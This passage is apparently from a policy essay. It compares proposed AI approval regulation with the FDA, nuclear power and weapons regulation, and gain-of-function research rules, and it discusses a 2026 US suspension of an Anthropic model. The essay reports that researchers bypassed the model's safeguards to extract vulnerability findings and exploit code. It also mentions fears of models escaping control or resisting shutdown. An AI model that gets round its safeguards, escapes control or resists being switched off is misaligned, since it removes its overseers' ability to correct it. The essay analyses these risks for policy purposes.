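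An approval agency would find it harder to deal with dangers that arise before release. A drug that fails its trials is not sold, and hardly anyone would want to steal it. But thieves could copy and use an unreleased AI model, and exceptionalists fear that such a model could escape its developer's control on its own. They therefore have reason to want an approval step before training, and this is the step that matters most to them. It is also the step at which officials would have the weakest evidence. With no model to test, officials would have to judge forecasts, results from smaller models and the quality of the developer's security.

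Models also change after approval. Developers update them, customers train them further on their own data, and programmers connect them to tools that let them carry out longer tasks. The agency could not review every change, but if it reviewed none, most people might soon be using versions it had never approved.

Enforcement is imperfect even for drugs. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised. Large AI training runs are easier to detect than most research because they need huge data centres, but more efficient training methods could make them harder to detect. A developer could also move to a country with laxer rules. An unapproved drug sold abroad mostly harms people there, but a dangerous AI model could harm people everywhere, so requiring approval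 in one country would provide limited protection.

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approval regulation may not exist yet, but don't rule it out. The FDA's powers grew over decades. From 1906 the government could inspect medicines and remove them from sale, but it had no veto over new drugs until 1938. AI regulators could likewise start with registration and reporting, and learn which tests are useful. Carpenter adds in his draft that governments may find AI rules easier to reverse than other rules, which would make early experiments less risky.

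This advice makes sense for harms that a country can survive. American drug law advanced mainly after disasters, including a poisonous antibiotic syrup that killed more than 100 people in 1937. Carpenter and Ezell concede that the worst AI risks might create a situation that is hard to escape, so they might require strict rules from the start. Their paper therefore gives exceptionalists a reason to build up testing now, but it doesn't show how they could be confident that an approval agency would recognise a dangerous model.

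### The vetting dispute of 2026

In early May 2026, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said that the Trump administration might release advanced models only after they had been "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug." The remark surprised people because the administration had spent its first year dismantling Biden's AI policies. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, responded by promising that Trump would keep empowering innovators, "not bureaucracy."

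Officials were drafting a much weaker plan than Hassett's comparison suggested. According to *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026), a leaked draft would have asked developers to give the government access to certain models for 90 days before launch, but it expressly ruled out compulsory licences. The National Security Agency would have run classified tests. Trump called off the signing on 21 May, saying the order "could have been a blocker."

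Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that the revision cut the period of government access to at most 30 days. David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on AI, understood the order to cover only models that bring a large jump in hacking ability. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that developers can decline to take part and 30 days may be too short to find the risks. Officials had until 1 August to define the covered models and set up the voluntary framework.

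This scheme isn't approval regulation by Carpenter and Ezell's definition, because companies don't have to test and the government has no veto. Mowshowitz reports in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases* that Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo, who disagree about much AI regulation, both thought the scheme was probably worse than nothing. Mowshowitz found that plausible, since the government had put little thought into the design, but he didn't think doing nothing was still a realistic option.

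Ten days after the signing, the government stopped a frontier model from being distributed anyway. On 9 June, the AI developer Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of cybersecurity partners. On 12 June it received a directive that barred all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the letter didn't explain the security concern in detail. The company switched both models off for everyone because, it later said, it couldn't check nationality in real time. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter.

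The concern came from researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could produce the same code. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official said that the company's reckless response to the problem had led to a loss of trust. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, and the official offered little technical evidence in public.

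The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick listed conditions in his letter, including cooperation on future models, and said the department could restore the restrictions. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

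For almost three weeks, one company faced something close to approval regulation, but under export law and without a published standard. If Anthropic's account is right, officials withdrew a useful product over a small risk that was already widespread, which is the kind of mistake critics of the FDA expect. Anthropic's repair was a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refuses harmless requests from programmers more often.

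Supporters of approval can also argue that no rule set an acceptable level of weakness for Fable 5's safeguards, even though the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had all examined them before launch. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. It has promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models, but that promise is voluntary. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026), the Federation of American Scientists was still asking for verifiable evidence in place of "institutional faith".

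### Which parts of the drug critique carry over

Officials at an AI agency would be blamed more for harmful approvals than for harmful delays, much as drug regulators are. If criminals used an approved model to shut down a hospital, Congress would want to know who had approved it, but nobody would trace a death to a diagnostic tool that arrived a year late. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* makes this its main objection. It adds that delay could be worse for AI than for drugs because a frontier model is useful across the economy. It also contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months that many AI models last. On those figures, a 90-day review would take up 20 to 30 per cent of a model's useful life, and a 30-day review 7 to 10 per cent.

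Delaying a new AI model may harm users less than delaying a new drug harms patients, because AI users can keep using the previous model. They miss only the improvement during the review, while a patient waiting for the first treatment for a disease may have nothing in the meantime. This argument is strong for a single short review but weaker if each delay also holds up the next model. An exceptionalist may count even that as a benefit, but only if the reduction in risk outweighs what people lose by waiting.

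Peltzman's criticism of the 1962 drug law applies less well to AI, because he was examining the requirement to prove that drugs work. An AI agency could judge safety alone and let customers decide whether a model is useful. But officials would still need some idea of a model's benefits before deciding how much risk to allow, as they do with chemotherapy.

The reforms that FDA critics favour would do little about catastrophic risks from AI. Reciprocity would let the most lenient trusted agency expose everyone to a dangerous model. Labels and star ratings help only buyers protect themselves, and a catastrophe would also harm people who never bought the product. The critique of drug regulation does apply almost in full to products whose users choose the risk themselves, such as medical chatbots. Exceptionalists should therefore oppose an agency with power over all AI products, and support at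 most a narrow one for models that might cause a catastrophe.

In *We Absolutely Do Not Need an FDA for AI*, an editorial in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, Mangu-Ward (2024) objects that nobody knows where AI is heading. She sees no reason to expect politicians to do better when the best experts disagree. But developers don't know either, and without an agency they decide for everyone whether to go ahead. Requiring approval would at least give the developer, which knows the most about its model, a reason to learn more.

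Her argument is stronger against the demand that a model be "proven safe". *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* asks who would define safety and how long the proof would take. If nobody knows how to prove that a highly capable model is safe, an honest agency would have to refuse every application, and the approval requirement would amount to a ban. Yudkowsky would accept that result, but someone who wants an agency in order to get safe AI sooner has to say what evidence would be enough.

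Critics also expect approval to favour large companies, which can pay for lawyers and survive delays. Javorsky, who supports an AI agency, admits that the cost of drug approval has made small companies dependent on big ones. Requiring approval only above a high threshold of training compute would exempt most small AI developers. But Carpenter and Ezell think approval may work best in an industry with few firms, so officials might come to prefer a concentrated industry.

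The free-speech objection is specific to the United States, where a drug-style licence for systems that produce text might be an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a government ban on speech before publication. An agency that tested only whether a model could break into computers or help make a pathogen would be easier to defend than one that judged the opinions in a model's output, though a court might still object.

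*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* recommends voluntary testing, shared standards and a rapid response to concrete threats, rather than approval. The Fable 5 suspension shows that a response can be rapid. Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 p.m. and switched the models off that night. But in this case the company obeyed, it controlled the computers that ran the models, and the suspected danger was a flaw in the safeguards. A similar order would do little about a model that people had already downloaded, or one that could resist being switched off.

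## Nuclear power and nuclear weapons as rival models

Both sides of the AI dispute cite nuclear technology. Critics of regulation point to nuclear power, because they think fear made it too expensive to replace coal. Supporters of strict rules point to nuclear weapons, because most countries have promised not to build them and let inspectors check. Altman told Congress that he favoured something like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors and is the agency that critics of nuclear regulation blame most. An exceptionalist who wants cheap reactors and few nuclear weapons has to explain whether AI is more like the reactors or the weapons.

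### How ALARA works

American radiation rules limit the dose that a worker or a member of the public may receive. They also require operators to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even when it is already under the limit. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*, notes that ALARA covers hospitals and universities as well as power plants.

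ALARA rests on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is completely safe. Suppose a dose of 100 millisieverts adds half a percentage point to someone's risk of dying of cancer. One millisievert, which is less than most people receive from natural sources in a year, would then add 0.005 percentage points. If a million people each received that dose, 50 of them would die of cancer as a result. The model therefore implies that reducing exposure further would always prevent more deaths.

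Jack Devanney, an engineer, rejects the linear no-threshold model in *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop*. As Jason Crawford (2021) of the Roots of Progress summarises his argument, cells repair damaged DNA but make more mistakes when damage comes quickly, so a dose spread over years should do less harm than the same dose received at once. Devanney would replace the model's straight line with an S-shaped curve, which keeps some risk at every dose but makes it far smaller at low ones. Crawford points out that researchers whose data Devanney uses did not always draw his conclusions. Richardson and colleagues (2023) also found evidence against him in a study of about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States, in which cancer deaths rose with dose even when doses were low.

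Devanney's economic objection to the ALARA rule doesn't depend on the shape of the curve. He writes in *ALARA* that officials proposed the rule in 1971, adopted it in 1975, and came to treat any safety spending as reasonable if nuclear power could still compete afterwards. Suppose coal power costs 5 cents a kilowatt-hour and a reactor can produce power for 4. Officials can then demand another cent's worth of safety. If an engineer invents a reactor that produces power for 3 cents, they can demand two cents' worth. Customers never get cheaper electricity, so investors have no reason to pay for a better design. Devanney adds that the rules tighten but don't loosen. Nuclear costs rose with the price of coal in the 1970s, but the rules stayed when coal became cheaper again.

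This claim is about how officials behave. The text of the rule is milder and requires operators to weigh the cost of an improvement against its benefit to public health. The 1975 guidelines valued that benefit at $1,000 for each unit of collective dose avoided, a figure that does not depend on the price of coal.

In its draft analysis of a 2026 proposal to remove ALARA and make several related changes, the NRC estimates that the industry would save about $9.53 million a year. American reactors generate nearly 800 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so even if they received all of those savings, they would save only about a thousandth of a cent per kilowatt-hour. The estimate leaves out benefits that the agency could not quantify, and it doesn't count money that companies spent decades ago on equipment the rule helped to justify. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that dropping ALARA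 would by itself make nuclear power cheap.

### Why reactors became expensive

Construction is the main expense of nuclear power. According to Devanney, American construction costs fell through the 1950s and 1960s as companies gained experience, then rose steeply from about 1970. He particularly blames backfitting, which means applying new rules to plants already under construction. Government auditors counted 23 changes at the Sequoyah plant that made builders add parts or tear out and rebuild existing ones. Work began in 1968 and was due to finish in 1973 at a cost of $300 million, but the plant opened in 1981 and cost $1.7 billion. General prices roughly doubled between 1973 and 1981, so inflation explains some of the increase, but not most of it.

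The most useful international evidence comes from Jessica Lovering and colleagues, who in 2016 published the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries. They used overnight costs, which exclude interest during construction. Costs rose sharply in the United States, but much less in many other countries, and in South Korea they fell. Lovering and colleagues concluded that rising costs are not inherent to the technology. That is consistent with Devanney's explanation, but also with others, since South Korea built the same designs repeatedly and kept its experienced crews. Excluding interest also understates the cost of long delays, and the Korean figures came from the country's own utility.

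Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that more than half of the rise in American plants' costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" expenses, such as engineering and supervising workers, rather than from reactor hardware. Later plants of a given design tended to cost more than the first, even though experience should have lowered costs. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of the increase. Hourly productivity at recent plants was as low as one-thirteenth of what the industry had expected. Regulation may have caused some of this shortfall, since crews get less done while they wait for inspectors, so the study does not establish exactly how much regulation raised costs.

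Even the free-market AIER's *Nuclear Power* (2026) cites technological complexity as well as government policy. It proposes removing the NRC from civilian nuclear policy entirely, but also repealing the Price-Anderson Act, which caps what reactor owners must pay after an accident. The cap subsidizes owners by shifting part of the risk to the public, which is also Soares's objection to limited liability. Government policy has therefore both raised and lowered the cost of reactors.

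The table shows costs and death rates. The costs are the bank Lazard's estimates for the United States, converted to 2010 dollars in AI Impacts' *nuclear power*. The death rates come from Our World in Data and include deaths from accidents and air pollution.

| Source of electricity | Cost per megawatt-hour | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | $129–198 | 0.03 |
| Coal | $65–159 | 24.6 |
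| Natural gas | $44–73 | 2.8 |
| Onshore wind | $26–54 | 0.04 |
| Large solar plants | $29–42 | 0.02 |

A one-gigawatt plant that runs 90 per cent of the time produces about 7.9 terawatt-hours a year. At these rates, a coal plant of that size would kill about 194 people a year, while a nuclear plant would kill one person every four years. The nuclear figure uses a low count of deaths from Chernobyl. Adding the World Health Organization's estimate of up to 9,000 eventual cancer deaths would raise the nuclear rate to about 0.12 deaths per terawatt-hour, roughly one two-hundredth of the rate for coal.

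The critics are therefore right that reactors are much safer than the coal plants they could have replaced. Devanney thinks better regulation could cut the cost to $30–40, about the same as solar. If he is right, fear of nuclear power led to a great many deaths in the decades when coal was the main alternative. The harm is smaller today because wind and solar are about as safe as nuclear and already cheap, although their output varies with the weather.

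### Licensing reform in 2025 and 2026

The United States is now trying some of the changes critics asked for. On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to rewrite its regulations and set a goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050. The Energy Department dropped ALARA in January 2026 without a direct replacement, according to the law firm Pillsbury. On 1 July the NRC proposed dropping it too, and separately proposed changes to licensing, oversight and siting, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026).

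Under the radiation proposal, operators would have to take more precautions as doses approached the limit, but wouldn't have to keep reducing doses that were already low. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* says existing operators could keep their current programmes. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the dose limits would not change. But the proposal would let some workers exceed an annual limit if their total over several years stayed under a cap, and would allow exceptions to the limit for the public in particular cases.

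AIP reports that the NRC would also keep the linear no-threshold model, although the executive order called it flawed. If the model is right, dropping ALARA means accepting a few preventable deaths in return for lower costs and clearer rules. That may be a good trade, but it is a judgement about how much safety is worth, which better science about low radiation doses would not settle.

Other changes are already final. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* describes an October 2026 rule that lets applicants submit test data from Energy Department and military reactor programmes. Opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, feared it would weaken independent review, and the NRC replied that applicants would still have to meet every existing requirement. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that a rule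 published in November sets deadlines for hearings on contested licences, usually on an 18-month schedule for a new commercial reactor. Later that month the NRC narrowed the work of its independent safety committee, which will no longer review the agency's safety research every three years. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) puts the savings at less than $400,000 a year.

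These reforms will eventually test the claim that regulation made reactors expensive, but their effect will be hard to isolate. New plants take years to build, and federal support and demand from data centres are changing at the same time. The agency has also been losing staff. Bradley Crowell, one of its commissioners, told Congress in May that the most experienced people had left and that interns would replace them. An agency with short deadlines and few experts may approve designs faster, or it may miss problems that lead to expensive repairs later.

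### Aaronson's warning

Aaronson thinks anti-nuclear activists left the world more dependent on fossil fuels, and he focuses on their certainty. They had plausible fears about bombs, meltdowns and waste, and he had never read of an activist who felt "a smidgen of doubt". An AI safety campaigner may be as certain, for equally plausible reasons, and turn out to be just as wrong.

Campaigners were only one cause of the decline of nuclear power, since construction problems and interest rates also mattered. One of Aaronson's readers suggested that many activists of the time expected oil to run out soon, and so could not have foreseen that fossil fuels would be used instead. Even so, the history is still a warning that stopping a technology has consequences of its own, which people who fear the technology tend not to look for.

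The example doesn't show that warnings about new technology are usually wrong. Showing that would require also counting the warnings that proved right, such as those about leaded petrol. Nor does the example show that AI is safe. The executives who promised that reactors were harmless were also certain, and serious accidents turned out to be far more likely than the industry's claim of one in a million per reactor-year. Aaronson uses the story mainly to explain why he distrusts detailed predictions about AI, including optimistic ones. He allows that the story could change again if warming from fossil fuels turned out to prevent an ice age.

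In his reply on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that a project can be judged on its own features. As an example, he imagines Osama bin Laden defending a supervirus laboratory by saying that exaggerated fear of progress has usually killed more people than progress has. He also thinks full-speed nuclear development would have caused "one or two more Chernobyls" but prevented tens of thousands of deaths from air pollution each year.

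Devanney's defence of nuclear power has the same structure. He expects about one release of radiation for every 3,000 years of reactor operation, so a world that ran mostly on nuclear power would have an accident every few years. He thinks the industry should admit this and learn from each accident, as airlines do. He would also let companies build test reactors before all the safety questions had been answered, with a regulator ready to shut them down. This approach is sensible if an accident is a local disaster, so someone who warns against betting everything, as Alexander does, can accept it for reactors and still reject it for AI.

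### How the weapons treaty works

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 1970, is a bargain between two groups of countries. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had tested weapons before 1967, and the treaty lets them keep their arsenals for the time being. They promise not to help anyone else get nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other member promises not to build or acquire nuclear weapons, and in return keeps the right to peaceful nuclear energy. Any member can withdraw on three months' notice.

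The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries without nuclear weapons keep their promise not to build them. Each country declares what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors compare these declarations with their own measurements, and install seals and cameras so that nobody can move material unnoticed. They aim to detect the loss of enough material for one bomb, which the IAEA puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235 in highly enriched form. Swabs from the walls of an enrichment plant can also reveal traces of uranium enriched beyond the declared level. Natural uranium contains 0.7 per cent uranium-235, most reactor fuel 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons material about 90 per cent.

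The IAEA cannot punish violations. If it finds one, it reports the country to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five recognised nuclear powers can veto a response.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. South Africa dismantled its small arsenal and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their soil. The treaty is only part of the reason so few countries have nuclear weapons. American protection also gave countries such as Germany and Japan less reason to want them, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop their weapons programmes.

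The Non-Proliferation Treaty has also had serious failures. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built weapons. Iraq joined and was regularly inspected, but it ran a secret enrichment programme at undeclared sites, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then sought wider powers to visit such sites. North Korea joined, cheated, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment plants that the IAEA had been inspecting, so Yudkowsky's idea of enforcing a technology ban with airstrikes has precedents. The five countries that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers have not disarmed.

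This record is good for a treaty whose failures people can survive. A tenth nuclear power would make war more likely, but it would still control its weapons, and fear of retaliation would give it a reason not to use them. If exceptionalists are right about the danger, a ban on superintelligence would have to be more reliable, because people might not survive even one violation. The great powers also accepted the weapons treaty after they had built their own arsenals, whereas an AI ban would require them to forgo something they badly want and don't yet have.

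### From uranium to chips

Controls on AI would have to work through advanced chips, much as controls on nuclear weapons work through uranium and plutonium. Togelius (2023) argues in *AI safety regulation threatens our digital freedoms* that the comparison fails in almost every respect, since a bomb requires mining, specialised centrifuges, billions of dollars and thousands of people, while AI requires mathematics that any computer can do.

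Togelius is right about scarcity for AI in general, but not for frontier AI as developers build it now. They train their largest models on tens of thousands of specialised chips, which few organisations can afford. In one respect, this makes cheating harder than it is with uranium, because a large cluster fills a warehouse while 25 kilograms of uranium fits in a suitcase. But the amount of uranium needed for a bomb depends mostly on physics, while the computing power needed for a given level of AI falls as researchers find better methods. If it halved every year, a model that took 100,000 chips would take about 100 of the same chips ten years later. A limit on computing power would therefore have to keep getting stricter, and would eventually cover machines that small companies own.

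Inspectors could easily find large data centres, but it would be harder to find out what the chips are doing. A centrifuge leaves physical traces of the uranium it has enriched, whereas a chip that has trained a forbidden model looks the same as one that has forecast the weather. Inspectors would need access to the building's records or to devices on the chips, such as those that supporters of Plan A want. Once training is over, a thief can copy the finished model onto a few hard drives, which satellites can't detect.

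Advanced AI chips are easier to control because few companies produce them. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest features. Hardly any other important industry depends on so few companies. China is spending heavily to build its own supply, though, so this advantage may not last.

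The comparison is most disputed over civilian use. In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, David Schneider-Joseph observes that uranium in large quantities has only two main uses, bombs and electricity. Governments can monitor the uranium without monitoring the countless ways people use electricity. AI chips are general-purpose, so anyone who wants to stop one use of them must monitor what all their users are doing. Schneider-Joseph, who has advised the American government on chip export controls, spent months looking for a way to identify only the dangerous uses while protecting everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one. He still supports some export controls and rules that make sellers check who their customers are, but thinks severe controls could lead to permanent authoritarian rule.

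Supporters of controls reply that governments can tell specialised chips from consumer ones. A data-centre chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, has unusually fast memory and connects to thousands of others, so rules for large clusters need not affect anyone's laptop. Even a rule that such chips may run only approved software would have a mild precedent in phones and game consoles, most of which run only software their makers have signed. This answers Togelius's claim that effective AI regulation would have to reach into everyone's personal devices, which would be true only if people could train dangerous models on them.

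The reply is a weaker answer to Schneider-Joseph. Hospitals, banks and film studios also rent data-centre chips, and somebody would have to check what they run, or at least how much. Phone owners who dislike the restrictions can buy a different computer, but a legal requirement would leave no such choice for the most powerful chips. The line between specialised and consumer chips isn't sharp either. In October 2023, American export rules covered the RTX 4090, a graphics card sold to gamers. Controls that apply only to very large clusters avoid most of these problems, but they work only while dangerous AI needs clusters that large.

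Know-how spreads easily in both fields. The basic design of a nuclear bomb is on the internet, and academics have published research for decades on lasers that might one day make enrichment cheaper. Governments have mostly tolerated this, because someone who knows how to build a bomb still needs the material. Even if a cheap method of enrichment appeared, governments could try to control the uranium ore. With AI, they would have no similar fallback if controls on chips stopped working. Far more people also work on AI, since a researcher who makes training cheaper can expect a large salary, while hardly anyone outside a government wants to improve nuclear weapons. Togelius adds that researchers who can't use one method will find another. That is a strong objection to rules about particular kinds of model, but a weaker one to limits on computing power, which apply to every method that needs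 a lot of it.

### Which comparison fits

The worst plausible accident determines whether AI should be regulated the way critics want reactors regulated or the way bombs are. If the worst AI failure would resemble Chernobyl, with terrible harm that ends and that engineers can study, then caution could easily cause more deaths than it prevents, as it probably did with nuclear power. If one failure could kill everyone, the history of reactor regulation is nearly irrelevant. Know-how, chips and civilian uses determine whether controls would work and how much money and freedom they would take away, but they don't affect which approach AI calls for.

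AI could therefore be as dangerous as nuclear weapons and as hard to contain as software. Control of frontier training looks feasible at present because there are few chip producers and the clusters are large, and it is perhaps easier in some ways than control of uranium. Cheaper training would make control harder, and no treaty could keep training expensive without also restricting research. Anyone who relies on the weapons comparison has to treat chip controls as a way to gain limited time, and has to make them much stricter than the nuclear treaty if a single violation would be fatal.

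Nuclear policy also offers a small precedent for supporting strict regulation of AI while opposing it elsewhere. The ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") principle is meant to limit small doses of radiation, while IAEA safeguards on the same material are meant to stop countries from building bombs. A government can relax ALARA without weakening safeguards, so someone can consistently support both cheaper reactors and strict inspections. To make the same argument about AI, an exceptionalist needs evidence that the risks of frontier models are more like those of nuclear weapons than those of reactors.

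## Restrictions on gain-of-function research

Exceptionalists want to restrict AI because a failure could do vast, irreversible harm to bystanders. They should therefore also want strict rules for other work with the same risks, such as gain-of-function research. The term covers any research that gives an organism new or enhanced properties, but the dispute is about experiments that may make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. Scientists do these experiments to predict how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines. If an enhanced virus escaped, it could infect people everywhere who had never agreed to the experiment.

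Alexander passes the test in principle, since he would stop a hypothetical supervirus laboratory run by Osama bin Laden. But that example doesn't show how he would treat a university with good intentions and careful staff.

In an online debate about AI policy among people worried about AI, one participant suggested that campaigners first win a ban on gain-of-function research, since it was the easier case and they would either gain experience or learn that their hopes were unrealistic. Another thought it was easy to persuade intellectuals that such a ban was a good idea. They argued about whether a ban could pass and mostly took its merits for granted. They didn't mention drug agencies, so their comments support only half of the exceptionalist position.

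Some opponents of AI regulation would make an exception for pathogens. Broughel, for example, accepts limits on software that would help people produce them, so he and the exceptionalists disagree mainly about whether AI itself should be restricted too.

### Escapes and expected deaths

Supporters of restriction multiply a small chance of escape by a very large number of deaths. Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of letting an enhanced virus escape, one escape in ten starts a pandemic, and the pandemic kills 10 million people. The expected toll is 0.001 × 0.1 × 10 million, or 1,000 deaths per laboratory per year. Yet twenty such laboratories working for ten years would have only about a 2 per cent chance of starting a pandemic, so their safety record would probably look excellent.

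All three numbers are open to dispute. Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* points to an article in the medical journal BMJ on the history of laboratory leaks, which describes them as "not uncommon". That history helps in estimating the first number, but a laboratory with the strictest containment should leak less often than an average one. It helps less with the second, because an infected worker may infect nobody else, and a virus that spreads well in laboratory animals may spread poorly in people. If escapes were 100 times rarer than in the illustration, the expected toll would fall from 1,000 deaths to 10.

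The research may also save lives. Suppose natural pandemics kill 10 million people every fifty years, or 200,000 a year on average. The twenty laboratories would have to reduce that toll by 10 per cent to offset the 20,000 deaths a year they would be expected to cause. If escapes were 100 times rarer, a reduction of 0.1 per cent would be enough. Only benefits that safer research could not provide should count towards either figure. People who disagree only about how often viruses escape can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the work is worth doing.

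Estimates of the risk from AI have a weaker basis than those for gain-of-function research, because laboratories have leaked pathogens before but no AI system has caused a catastrophe. The argument about harm to bystanders applies almost in full to gain-of-function research. The argument about irreversibility applies fully only to the worst pathogens, because humanity would survive most pandemics and could change the rules afterwards.

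### From bird flu to a funding ban

The modern dispute began in 2011 and 2012 over studies of how H5N1 bird flu might become transmissible. Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka ran the best-known experiments. The US government introduced an oversight policy in 2012 for "dual use" research, meaning work that people could misuse to do harm, and added rules for research institutions in 2014. That year it also paused funding for some gain-of-function work. It dropped the pause about three years later and adopted a review framework in 2017 for research on potential pandemic pathogens.

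In 2023 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity found that this framework could overlook some dangerous research. The board thought the extra review was generally appropriate but wanted clearer instructions and a larger role for scientists and their institutions. It also recommended asking what pathogen an experiment might produce, regardless of the method used. The government issued a broader policy in 2024.

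President Trump's Executive Order 14292, issued in May 2025, suspended federally funded work that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research and ordered a replacement for the 2024 policy. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026, and officials released it eight days later. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the director of the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, called the policy the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research.

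The policy bars federal agencies from funding "dangerous" gain-of-function research. They may fund "potential" gain-of-function research only after a new independent body has reviewed it to make sure it isn't "dangerous". This body should normally give its recommendation within 90 days. Agencies also may not fund life sciences research in countries of concern, or by institutions and individuals of concern elsewhere abroad.

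The rules in late 2026 are partly transitional. The government gave agencies until mid-October to create the review body and until mid-November to issue guidance. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The 2025 suspension stays in force until the agencies finish. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that projects flagged under a June 2025 NIH pause remain suspended in the meantime. Separate federal controls on listed pathogens and on exports still apply.

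The ban applies only to federal funding, so a private company that takes no federal money may continue this research, though the government encourages it to adopt similar oversight and warns that refusal may affect future grants. Universities with federal funding must report privately funded work of this kind every year. The law firm Jones Day (2026) noted in November that the government says it needs a new statute to stop all such research.

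### What virologists object to

Prohibited research includes work that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. These outcomes include making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it resist vaccines, changing which species it infects, reviving an extinct pathogen and creating mirror organisms. Research is classed as "potential" if experts would expect it to have a non-trivial chance of such an outcome. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* points out that institutions will need a defensible way to tell a substantial risk from mere potential.

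Even familiar work could be difficult to assess. A virologist who adapts a human virus to mice so that she can test a vaccine changes which species it infects. Whether she can get a grant then depends on how likely and serious somebody thinks the harm could be. She must certify her assessment in writing, and her institution could lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years for a violation. A cautious university may therefore discourage projects that reviewers would have allowed.

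The ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, says the prohibited categories are so broad that stopping the research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather spend money on safe facilities and training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Infectious disease and biosafety experts gave a similar warning in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026). The policy does allow researchers to develop essential vaccines and treatments, and it provides for faster review in an emergency. Those provisions protect work clearly aimed at a product, but they do less for a scientist studying how a virus changes before anyone knows which vaccine will be needed.

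Exceptionalists can't easily dismiss these objections, because they make the same ones about drug approval. Someone who counts the unseen deaths from delay against the FDA also has to count them against restrictions on this research, and argue that the benefit of preventing pandemics would outweigh them.

Virologists also disagree among themselves. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson welcomes the ban and says it covers the Fouchier and Kawaoka experiments. He approves of case-by-case review for the grey areas, because no list could include everything biologists might do.

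AI regulators face the same choice between a list and a judgement. A rule that covers every model above some amount of training compute is fairly clear, but it misses a dangerous model trained with less compute. A rule based on what a model might do can cover that model too, but developers won't always know in advance whether the rule applies to them. The objection about lost defensive work also applies to AI, since a system that finds flaws in software can help the people who repair them. Segal's preference for safer facilities is harder to apply. Biologists have long experience of containment, since NIH introduced its first guidelines for genetic engineering nearly fifty years ago, but AI developers have little experience of containing a system that might try to escape.

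### Rand Paul's review board

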